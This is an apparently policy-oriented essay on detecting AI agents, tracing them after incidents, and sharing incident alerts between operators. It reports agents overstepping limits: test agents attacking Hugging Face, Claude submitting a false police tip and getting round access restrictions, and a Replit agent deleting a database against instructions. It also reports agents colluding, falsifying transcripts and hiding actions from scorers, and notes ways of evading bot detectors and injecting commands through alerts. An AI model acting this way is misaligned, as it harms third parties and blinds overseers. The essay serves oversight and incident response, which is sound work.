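Payment firms know the amount, the shop and the account holder, whose identity they have usually checked. They generally can't tell whether the account holder or an agent entered the card number. Chan and colleagues propose that banks could refuse agents that lack an identifier from a trusted company, but an agent could avoid this check by using the bank's ordinary web page as a person would. The bank could require proof of human identity for risky transactions, although agents might forge or steal the documents.

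### Telling an agent from a person

If an agent can pass for a human visitor, the website has to recognise it from its behaviour. Automation alone is not suspicious. Bots make up 30% to 50% of web traffic, according to figures cited in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), but what the industry calls bad bots account for only about 14% of traffic. Websites want to allow search engines and helpful agents while blocking the rest.

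Browsing agents are harder to spot than older bots, which usually followed fixed scripts, because they typically operate a real browser and do everyday tasks. In *FP-Agent*, Wang (2026) built a website to record how seven browsing agents and a group of people behaved while booking flights, shopping and using a forum. Browser details helped little, because several agents shared the same ones. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from people and from each other. Wang's software detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught one.

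This suggests that websites could detect agents much better than they do now. But while radar can detect a satellite without a previous example of it, Wang trained the software on the behaviour of known agents, and an undeclared agent may be one that nobody has studied.

*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) reports tests of four classifiers, three of which let between 30% and 39% of AI agents through as human. The fourth caught every agent, but it relied on incidental clues, such as the absence of scrolling or of mouse movement before a click. A developer could remove such clues, for example by making the agent scroll, perhaps without meaning to evade detection.

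Detection software can also mistake humans for agents. Suppose a shop gets 100,000 visits a day, of which 2,000 are by undeclared agents. Software that misses 30% of the agent visits would catch 1,400. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the 98,000 human visits, that would add 980 false alarms, about 41% of all the visits it flagged. The shop could reasonably ask flagged visitors to pass an extra check, but it would be unwise to report them all as rogue agents. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that ordinary scripts can also use agent software to pose as agents. Their operators could be tempted to do this if websites start to give agents special access.

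Other researchers are trying to tell agents apart. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) combines traffic timing, technical details of the connection and behaviour in the browser to identify which agent system is visiting. This is harder because the user's instructions also affect these traces. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) infers which model is driving an agent, but only among agents that use the same browser software.

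Even if these methods worked perfectly, they would identify only a product or model, which thousands of operators may share, much like identifying a satellite's manufacturer but not its owner. Satellite trackers can at least follow an object they cannot name, but an agent can return to a website with a different browser and internet address, leaving little to connect the two visits. It would therefore be hard to compile a catalogue of undeclared agents like the hobbyists' list of secret satellites.

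### An agent on a home computer

Agents on private hardware are the hardest to detect. For example, someone could download an open-weight model and use it on a home computer to buy 300 concert tickets for resale.

| Party | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | At most, that many people have downloaded the model | Everything this agent does |
| Cloud host | Nothing, because the agent does not use one | Everything this agent does |
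| Broadband provider | When the computer connects, where to and how much data it sends | The contents of encrypted pages |
| Ticket website | The orders, the internet address and the behaviour in the browser | The instructions, and any orders on other sites |
| Card company | The payments and the cardholder's name | Whether a person or an agent placed the orders |

*Known By Their Actions* cites earlier research that identified which websites people visited from patterns in their encrypted traffic, with over 98% accuracy. So the broadband provider might well notice that a customer was visiting a ticket site all night, even if the traffic was encrypted.

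When a ticket reseller uses an unreported agent, the two most useful clues are held by different companies. The ticket website can detect that the buying looks automated, and the card company knows who is paying. Together they could probably find the reseller within a day. An agent that posts fake reviews would be harder to trace because it spends no money, so no card company has a name to link to it. In both cases, outsiders can observe almost nothing about the agent until it acts on somebody else's system.

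### Hugging Face, July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested how much the operator and the victim could each see. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents in the test communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and some 700 of them joined the attack. The dates below come from METR, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

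| Date in July | What Hugging Face knew or did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing yet | Launched the test agents, which it believed were isolated |
| 11–13 | The attack peaked; Hugging Face detected it around the end of this period | Did not know about the attack |
| 16 | Announced that an AI agent system had attacked it, but did not know which model was involved | Had not connected the attack with its own test |
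| 17 | Heard from OpenAI | Asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 | – | Received an alert from an internal monitoring tool |
| 20 | – | Found evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 | – | Accepted responsibility publicly |

On 17 July OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact, but neither knew that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already called in outside investigators and the police, but it did not know to ask OpenAI to check its own systems, so a better contact list would not have helped.

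Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI had much fuller records. Hugging Face used AI to sort through security signals, then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Forlini reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the staff running the test. OpenAI later admitted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

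Investigators may have an agent's records and still be unable to read them all. METR's team of three had access to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, but these were so long that the team had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. The test agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though only on a small scale. An operator's log is therefore weaker evidence if the agent can alter it. Hugging Face's own records had the advantage of coming from outside OpenAI's systems.

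An identifier could have saved the most time. If OpenAI's network had attached one to all traffic from its test agents, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI as soon as it noticed the attack. But OpenAI believed the agents could not reach the internet, so it had little reason to label their traffic. The agents could hardly be trusted to label it themselves, since many were trying to hide their actions from the test's scoring system.

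An ordinary register of AI products would have helped little, because the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A confidential register of hacking tests in progress might have helped more. Hugging Face had noticed that the attacking software seemed to be based on a security research tool. With a list of the companies running such tests that weekend, it could have asked each one to check its agents, even if every entry wrongly listed the agents as isolated.

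Hugging Face's public announcement on 16 July was a kind of shared alert. OpenAI responded within a day, but as a possible victim. A private alert to AI developers a few days earlier, with technical traces of the attack and a request to look for them in their tests, might have helped OpenAI find the source sooner. That alert would have come too late to stop most of the attack on Hugging Face. But METR mentions that OpenAI's own infrastructure was compromised afterwards, and an earlier discovery might have prevented that.

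### The false police tip

The second case was much less serious, but it went unnoticed for longer. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 visited a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and submitted a made-up tip. Anthropic had told it to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions barred it from logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms.

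The writer of the message said they might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, but the web page contained no description. Nothing in the message indicated a link to Anthropic or an AI, so even a suspicious officer would not have known whom to call.

No officer read the tip at the time. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the website's system marked it as spam, and Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the event. Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October, and they then found the tip in the website's records, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

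The spam filter probably saved detectives time, without identifying the tip as AI-written. It also hid the problem from the police, who might otherwise have discovered that the tip was false.

An identifier would have helped if the website's software had been set up to act on it. The police could have set their form to reject submissions from automated agents, or to put them in a separate queue with the operator's contact details. If the identifier had appeared only in the request's technical data, the tip would still have gone to spam and nobody would have called Anthropic.

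A registry entry could not have warned the police, because the test chose pages at random and Anthropic did not know which sites the agent would visit. Writing the entry might have prompted somebody to ask whether the agent should be allowed to submit forms. Blocking form submissions would have prevented the tip, with or without a registry.

A shared alert could have shortened only the last nine days. Before 28 September, nobody knew there was anything to report.

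The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact. It notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

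### When operators can't see their own agents

Anthropic had trouble finding incidents in its own records. In July it used AI agents to scan about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests, and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The search missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while gathering material for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. Software checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

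That result is reassuring about the worst cases, but getting it took a huge search, and the January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic considers the police tip significantly less severe than those four incidents, so a search for serious break-ins might reasonably have passed over it.

In the four earlier incidents, as in OpenAI's, the operator believed that its agents had no access to the open internet. Rules that require operators to declare their agents depend on operators knowing what their agents are doing, and in these cases two of the best-equipped AI companies did not. Radar also helps with this problem for satellites, because it can show an operator that its own satellite has drifted off course.

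The nearest equivalent for an AI company would be a monitor that records all outgoing network traffic and that the company's agents cannot alter. If a supposedly isolated agent contacted an outside server, the monitor could raise an alarm without determining why. It would have been less useful for the police tip, because Anthropic had deliberately given that agent internet access, and the monitor would have had to distinguish one unauthorised form submission from many ordinary web requests.

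Companies have a strong reason to install such monitors, but outsiders could not easily verify that the monitors work. The second premise is therefore only partly true. Victims can often detect harmful activity on their own systems, but they may not be able to trace it, and the operator may not know where it came from either.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

If broadband providers, websites and card companies pooled their records in one place, investigators could find the ticket reseller almost immediately, but they could also find out what millions of other people had bought, read or asked an agent to do. Chan and colleagues warn that once agents handle much of daily life, information about agents may amount to information about their users. Governments could use that information to watch people.

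Companies would gain power too. A few cloud hosts dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would mean monitoring much of society. If banks and shops accepted agents only from approved companies, users would have to agree to those companies' terms, even if the agents logged far too much or worked badly in the users' languages. Large companies might also lobby for approval rules that shut out smaller rivals.

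Treating every self-run agent as suspect could also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, their safety filters blocked its requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving its systems. A rule against unregistered private agents might have slowed its efforts to stop the attack.

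Supporters of more visibility can answer that the records should serve a narrow purpose. Companies might collect them only for high-risk activities and share only the necessary details. A bank investigating a fraud may need to know which company ran an agent, but not what else the customer asked it to do. This protects most everyday activity if the purpose stays narrow. But governments often find new uses for existing data, so legally limiting its use protects people less than not collecting it.

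A stronger safeguard is to keep the records separate. The ticket website and the card company could each hold their own and join them only for a particular investigation, so that no single employee or hacker could see everything. Chan and colleagues also suggest data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide who may use the information. But keeping the records separate also preserves the blind spots that let an undeclared agent go unnoticed.

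The law could also require investigators to get a warrant before combining records about a named person, similar to the independent approval that Chan and colleagues suggest for access to logs. A warrant requirement is better suited to tracing an agent after it has caused harm than to issuing urgent warnings. It also depends on independent courts, and in an authoritarian state the same government may control the police, the judge and the cloud host.

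These safeguards help justify investigating specific harms, but they do little to justify watching all agents continuously. A fast warning often doesn't need personal data. For example, Hugging Face could have sent other companies the technical traces that the attackers left on its servers without revealing what its customers had been doing.

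## Alerts between AI operators and who must act on them

An alert about AI agents could take three forms:

- A forecast warns operators that their agents are likely to cause a loss together at a stated time. The CDM does this for satellites.
- An alarm tells an operator that something is going wrong now, such as an agent flooding a website or a malicious instruction spreading between companies.
- A report describes harm, or a narrow escape, so that others can avoid repeating it.

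Reports about agents are fairly common, and some laws require them. Alarms also exist, but they mostly depend on one company knowing whom to call at another. No service appears to send forecasts about encounters between different operators' agents, and none of the schemes described below would do so.

### 487 incidents involving agents

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, September 2026) describes the largest collection of reports devoted to agents, with 487 records of events that came to light between 2022 and 5 September 2026. The collection draws on public sources and doesn't rely on operators to declare anything, so despite its name it works more like a satellite catalogue than a registry.

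The compilers include an event only if it involves something specific to agents, such as tool use or delegated authority, and they can retrieve a source and quote words from it that show the event happened. They leave out deepfakes, studies of biased output and ordinary tricks that make a chatbot say something forbidden. Their search produced 602 candidates, of which 115 were duplicates. They did not count another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a source for them.

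Each record has a permanent number and fields for:

- the kind of system and how independently it acted;
- what set the event off;
- whether the agent acted, was the target, or gave a person bad output to act on;
- the consequences, and whether anyone suffered real harm;
- any safeguard, whether it failed, and any later fix.

If a source is silent on a field, the record marks it as unknown.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
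|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in normal use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed to or by the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Real harm occurred in 184 of the 487 cases, or 38%. That percentage doesn't measure how dangerous agents are, because it would fall if researchers published more demonstrations. Nobody knows how many agents ran without incident, so a failure rate can't be calculated from the records. Each record also covers one event, regardless of the number of victims, so an attack by 700 agents would get one record.

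The 92 failures without an attacker are more informative. In one, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 after repeated instructions not to change anything. Kumar and colleagues compared their records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. All of those tests involve an attacker, so a company that relied on them would not test for a failure like Replit's.

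Two people checked every record, but the second could see the first one's labels, so the check was not independent. The compilers also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. Missing detail is the bigger limitation for a warning service. In 390 cases, the sources don't show whether safeguards worked, and the agent's access to tools is listed as unknown in all 487. The collection can help someone design better tests, but it does not alert the operators of similar agents.

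### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a proposal published on 4 August 2026, would add a duty to notify. It comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

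Members would report any case in which an AI system entered another organisation's system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a real target after its operator suspected a problem. They would also report some near misses and preserve the agent's instructions, actions, permissions and credentials as evidence. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives most of the deadlines:

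- Members tell affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive adds a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.
- They send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
- They publish preliminary facts within 30 days, where appropriate.
- They report on their fixes within 90 days.

Under the draft, an operator could not avoid reporting an event by saying that it thought its agents were in a simulation, because "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." The draft would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but its deadlines would have made little difference, because most of the delay came before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The false police tip might not have been reportable, since the agent filled in a public form and did not break into anything.

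SAFE could be more useful for near misses. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell, a security specialist at Suzu Labs, who expects near misses to be the most valuable part of the initiative. If an agent tests a boundary and fails to get through, nobody outside the company normally hears about it, although other companies may be running similar agents. Krell adds that there may be no software patch to issue, because the problem is how the agent behaves.

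SAFE is still a draft, and the Open Secure AI Alliance lists it on its website as a request for comments. The alliance became part of the Linux Foundation in September (Linux Foundation, 2026). An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been very little pushback. But Cybersecurity Dive reported that in August the alliance included neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, whose agents caused the best-known incidents.

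### What the largest developers already share

OpenAI and Anthropic share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose other members are Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The agreement they signed in March 2025 covers weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security.

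Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of prompts that defeat models' safeguards and information about security flaws, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum says this has made their models safer, but it has published too little detail for outsiders to judge by how much. It plans to let other AI developers take part. Just Security notes that SpaceXAI and all smaller companies are currently outside the arrangement.

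This kind of sharing resembles satellite operators exchanging lists of faulty thrusters. A newly discovered weakness is worth sharing because it may affect every agent built on a model, but the exchange doesn't cover what a particular agent is about to do. A wholesaler dealing with these companies' agents isn't a member, so it wouldn't receive the information.

### Legal duties in the EU and California

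Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

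California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Most qualifying incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, but the law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls.

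Both laws require reports only for incidents far more serious than a cancelled order or a crashed booking site. The reports go to governments, and neither law requires a developer to warn every other operator whose agents might be affected. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### A draft forecast for two purchasing agents

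A forecast would require information about what two agents plan to do to the same resource, which none of these schemes collects. The following illustration adapts the CDM, but no such message is in use.

Suppose a café chain's agent plans to order 40 coffee machines and a hotel group's agent plans to order 50. Both will order between two and three o'clock from the same wholesaler, which has 60 in stock. The wholesaler's software confirms orders immediately but checks stock only overnight. Once its order is confirmed, each firm books fitters for the next morning at a non-refundable $120 per machine.

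If both orders go through, the firms will be 30 machines short and will waste $3,600 on fitters. Either order alone would waste nothing, so this is a dangerous encounter as defined earlier. It would have been ordinary competition if the software had told the second buyer that only 20 machines were left. That buyer would have been disappointed but would not have paid for idle fitters.

Suppose the firms' past plans suggest a 90% chance that the café chain will order as declared and an 80% chance that the hotel group will. If these chances are independent, both orders will go ahead with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The café chain might receive this:

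| Field | Closest item for satellites | Hypothetical content |
|---|---|---|
| Agents involved | Identity of the two objects | The café chain's agent and one other, under a pseudonym |
| Shared resource | None, since the CDM gives positions | One model of coffee machine at a named wholesaler |
| Expected time | Time of closest approach | 8 December 2026, 14:00 to 15:00 UTC |
| Estimated loss | Miss distance, loosely | $1,000 to $5,000 between the two firms |
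| Confidence | Covariance and probability of collision | 72% chance that both orders go ahead |
| Contact | Operators' contact lists | The warning service's duty desk, which can reach both firms |
| Proposed action | None | Hold the order until the wholesaler confirms that it has reserved the stock |

The loss is a range because an exact figure would reveal the size of the rival's order. A café chain that knew the stock level and the price of fitters could calculate from a $3,600 loss that there was a shortage of 30 machines, and therefore that its rival wanted 50. With the range, it learns only that the rival's order is for between about 28 and 62.

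### Slow, pause, withdraw permission or call a person

The operator should then respond if doing so costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. Here the expected loss is 72% of $3,600, or about $2,600. If delaying the order by an hour costs the café chain $50, the chain should wait, at least if the two firms count their losses together. But if only 1% of such alerts were real, as in the worst screening example earlier, waiting would save an expected $36, less than the $50 it costs, and the chain would do better to go ahead with the order.

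| Response | When it helps | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent down | Many requests are overloading a service | A single harmful action still goes ahead |
| Pause it | The danger will soon pass | The agent stops halfway, perhaps after paying but before booking |
| Withdraw a permission | The agent may not obey an instruction to stop | Other work that needs the permission stops too |
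| Call a person | The loss is large or unclear and there is time | The harm happens before anyone answers |

Slowing or pausing one task disrupts little and is easy to reverse, so software could do it automatically. Withdrawing a payment card is safer if the agent may be at fault, because the card issuer enforces the limit. The fourth premise, that a warning reaches someone able to act, therefore needs to allow for software as the first recipient. A five-minute response from a duty engineer would be excellent for satellites but far too slow for an agent that places an order every second.

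### If both agents react alike

Both firms might pause for an hour and then clash at four o'clock. Both might switch to a second wholesaler with 60 machines and cause the same shortage there. A forecast could also make each agent hurry to order first, which would make the clash happen sooner.

Random choice helps a little. If two agents each toss a coin to decide whether to give way, exactly one gives way half the time. Otherwise they toss again, and after three rounds there is still a one-in-eight chance that they are undecided. A fixed rule is faster, but operators can exploit it. If the first to file a plan has priority, firms will file plans for purchases they may never make. If the less flexible agent has priority, every operator will describe its agent as inflexible.

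NASA and SpaceX designed a board for their satellites on which one operator claims responsibility for moving. Such a board would avoid some of this, but it works less well for purchases. If the warning service asks the hotel group to cut its order to 20, the shortage disappears, but the hotel group can work out that its rival wants 40. A service that tells competing buyers how much each may order also comes close to dividing up a market.

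It is better to leave the decision to the wholesaler, which owns the stock. It can reserve machines for the first order that arrives and tell the second buyer what is left. This is why the draft message includes a request for the café chain to wait for a reservation. A wholesaler that always did this would not need the forecast. Similarly, a bank can set money aside for a pending payment, and a calendar can lock a slot while someone fills in the form. Forecasts are more useful when nobody controls the shared resource, as with a market price, or when several companies each control part of it.

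### False and malicious alerts

If an operator pauses its agent after every alert, rivals can stop the agent by triggering alerts. If each pause lasts 15 minutes, 96 false alerts a day are enough to stop it completely. Rivals can also cause pauses without forging messages. For example, the hotel group could declare that it will order all 60 machines every afternoon, let the forecasts delay the café chain, and never buy any.

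Digital signatures would stop outsiders from impersonating the warning service, and the service could limit how many alerts any one company can trigger. Neither measure would catch a member that lies about its plans, but checking those plans against its later behaviour, as suggested earlier, would. If the hotel group ordered on only 5 of 100 declared afternoons, the service would soon stop issuing forecasts based on its plans. The service could also charge a deposit for each plan and keep it if the firm repeatedly failed to order, though honest firms whose needs change would sometimes lose money.

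Alarms are easier to check than forecasts. If a website's owner complains that an agent is sending 500 requests a second, the operator can check its own log. The café chain can't check a forecast this way because it isn't allowed to see the hotel group's plan. It therefore makes sense to let an unverified forecast delay only one order, and only briefly. A larger step, such as switching off all the company's agents, should require evidence the operator can confirm itself.

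An alert could also contain an attack. An agent that reads the alert might obey a command hidden in the "proposed action" field, so that field should offer only a fixed list of choices. The alert should go to the software that controls the agent's permissions, not to the agent. This also keeps a misbehaving agent from learning that someone has noticed it.

### Who may order a stop

The operator can stop its own agent, and the principal can usually cancel the task. A company whose system an agent is using can block that agent, but the agent may carry on elsewhere. A model developer or cloud host can cut off the operator entirely, but doing so because of one bad shopping agent might also halt the operator's other services, such as a hospital's scheduling software.

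A warning service would have no authority unless its members granted it by contract or a government granted it by law. Giving the service power to stop agents would make false alerts much more dangerous, and the engineers who planned the satellite trial expected countries to reject a central authority of that kind. The service could instead ask the operator to act within a stated time. If nobody replied, it would send the evidence to the affected companies, which could block the agent from their own systems. Broader orders could be left to a regulator or court, with an emergency procedure for agents that threaten life or essential services.

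Some autonomous products in the 2025 index had no documented way to stop an agent, so even an operator who receives an accurate warning and wants to act on it may be unable to.

### Why a firm might keep quiet

A company that reports an incident may be sued, lose customers or reveal a weakness it has not yet fixed. SAFE's draft includes no legal protection for companies that disclose damaging facts. Companies sometimes disclose them anyway. In September 2026, OpenAI published reports of six incidents in which its agents had, among other things, made up data, put files on the public internet without permission and hidden mistakes (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). But a company that reports voluntarily can choose which incidents to publish.

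An operator's incentive to send an alert depends largely on how much of the harm it would suffer itself. Suppose an operator discovers a fault that could cause $1 million of damage. A prompt alert has a 50% chance of preventing the damage but would cost the operator $100,000 in legal fees and lost business. If all the damage would fall on the operator, the alert saves it $500,000 on average, more than it costs to send. If only a tenth of the damage would fall on the operator, the expected saving is $50,000, so it loses money by sending the alert, even though the alert would leave everyone together $400,000 better off.

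AI companies' behaviour fits this pattern. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about adversarial distillation, the practice of collecting large numbers of a model's answers in order to copy it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) called the collaboration rare. The copying hurt all three companies directly, whereas sellers whose agents keep prices high together profit from the harm and have no reason to report it. The fifth premise, that operators gain enough from sharing to take part, is therefore much stronger for attacks on AI companies than for harm that operators' agents do to others.

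### Whether competition law stands in the way

Competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other, and Just Security argues that uncertainty about it has deterred AI companies from responding together to distillation. Companies can ask US authorities for an opinion in advance, but the answer often takes months. OpenAI seems less worried. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI's head of global policy said the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google needed no exemption from competition law.

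Most of the competition experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that harm competition. The experts were asked whether rivals may agree to slow the release of new AI capabilities, which should be much harder to defend than telling another company that its agent is attacking a server.

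Forecasts are riskier than alarms because they rely on information about future purchases and prices, which competitors are not supposed to exchange. An independent service that kept each firm's plans from the others would reduce the risk. It could also ask the authorities to approve its rules once, before it opened, so that members would not need legal advice about each alert.

A bill that four members of Congress introduced in July 2026 would give companies a defence if they shared AI security information in good faith. They would have to prove their good faith, and the defence would not cover price-fixing or dividing up markets, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. A trade group quoted by Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) says the bill also covers the risk of losing control of AI. The bill has not become law, and it would probably not apply to the coffee-machine forecast, because the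 forecast has nothing to do with national security.

### Voluntary exchange or legal duty

Supporters of voluntary exchange point to aviation. SAFE is modeled on a confidential NASA system through which people in aviation can voluntarily report safety problems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that companies will share less if doing so can trigger penalties or a formal duty to report. It also warns that vague duties produce so many reports that officials may miss the important ones, and that short deadlines produce unreliable accounts of the cause. The Forum's members have an interest in this conclusion because such duties would bind them, but the argument is plausible for near misses, since a regulator can't easily punish a company for hiding an event that left no victim and no outside trace.

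The case for voluntary reporting is much less persuasive once somebody else has been harmed. A voluntary system lets the operator weigh its own embarrassment against a stranger's loss, and the companies with the worst records have the most to gain by staying out. This puts competitors that report honestly at a disadvantage, which a legal duty removes by applying to everyone. A discussion draft in the US House would have obliged AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue to report accidents to a federal centre, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

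Mandatory reporting can work alongside a confidential exchange. The law could require operators to tell victims promptly and to report serious harm to a regulator. Near misses could go to the exchange, and courts would be barred from using its records against the company that supplied them. This protection should cover the report, not the underlying conduct, or a company could escape liability for an accident by describing it to the exchange. Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip. A duty to notify anyone affected within 72 hours would have cut that by six days, without requiring the company to know the cause.

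The Forum points out that requiring companies to report incidents does not give anyone the capacity to respond, and this applies to both approaches. A small firm could file every form on time and still have nobody available on a Sunday who knows how to pause its agent. The law could therefore also require operators of higher-risk agents to keep a reachable contact and a working stop control, and to test both regularly. An unannounced call once or twice a year would show whether they work.
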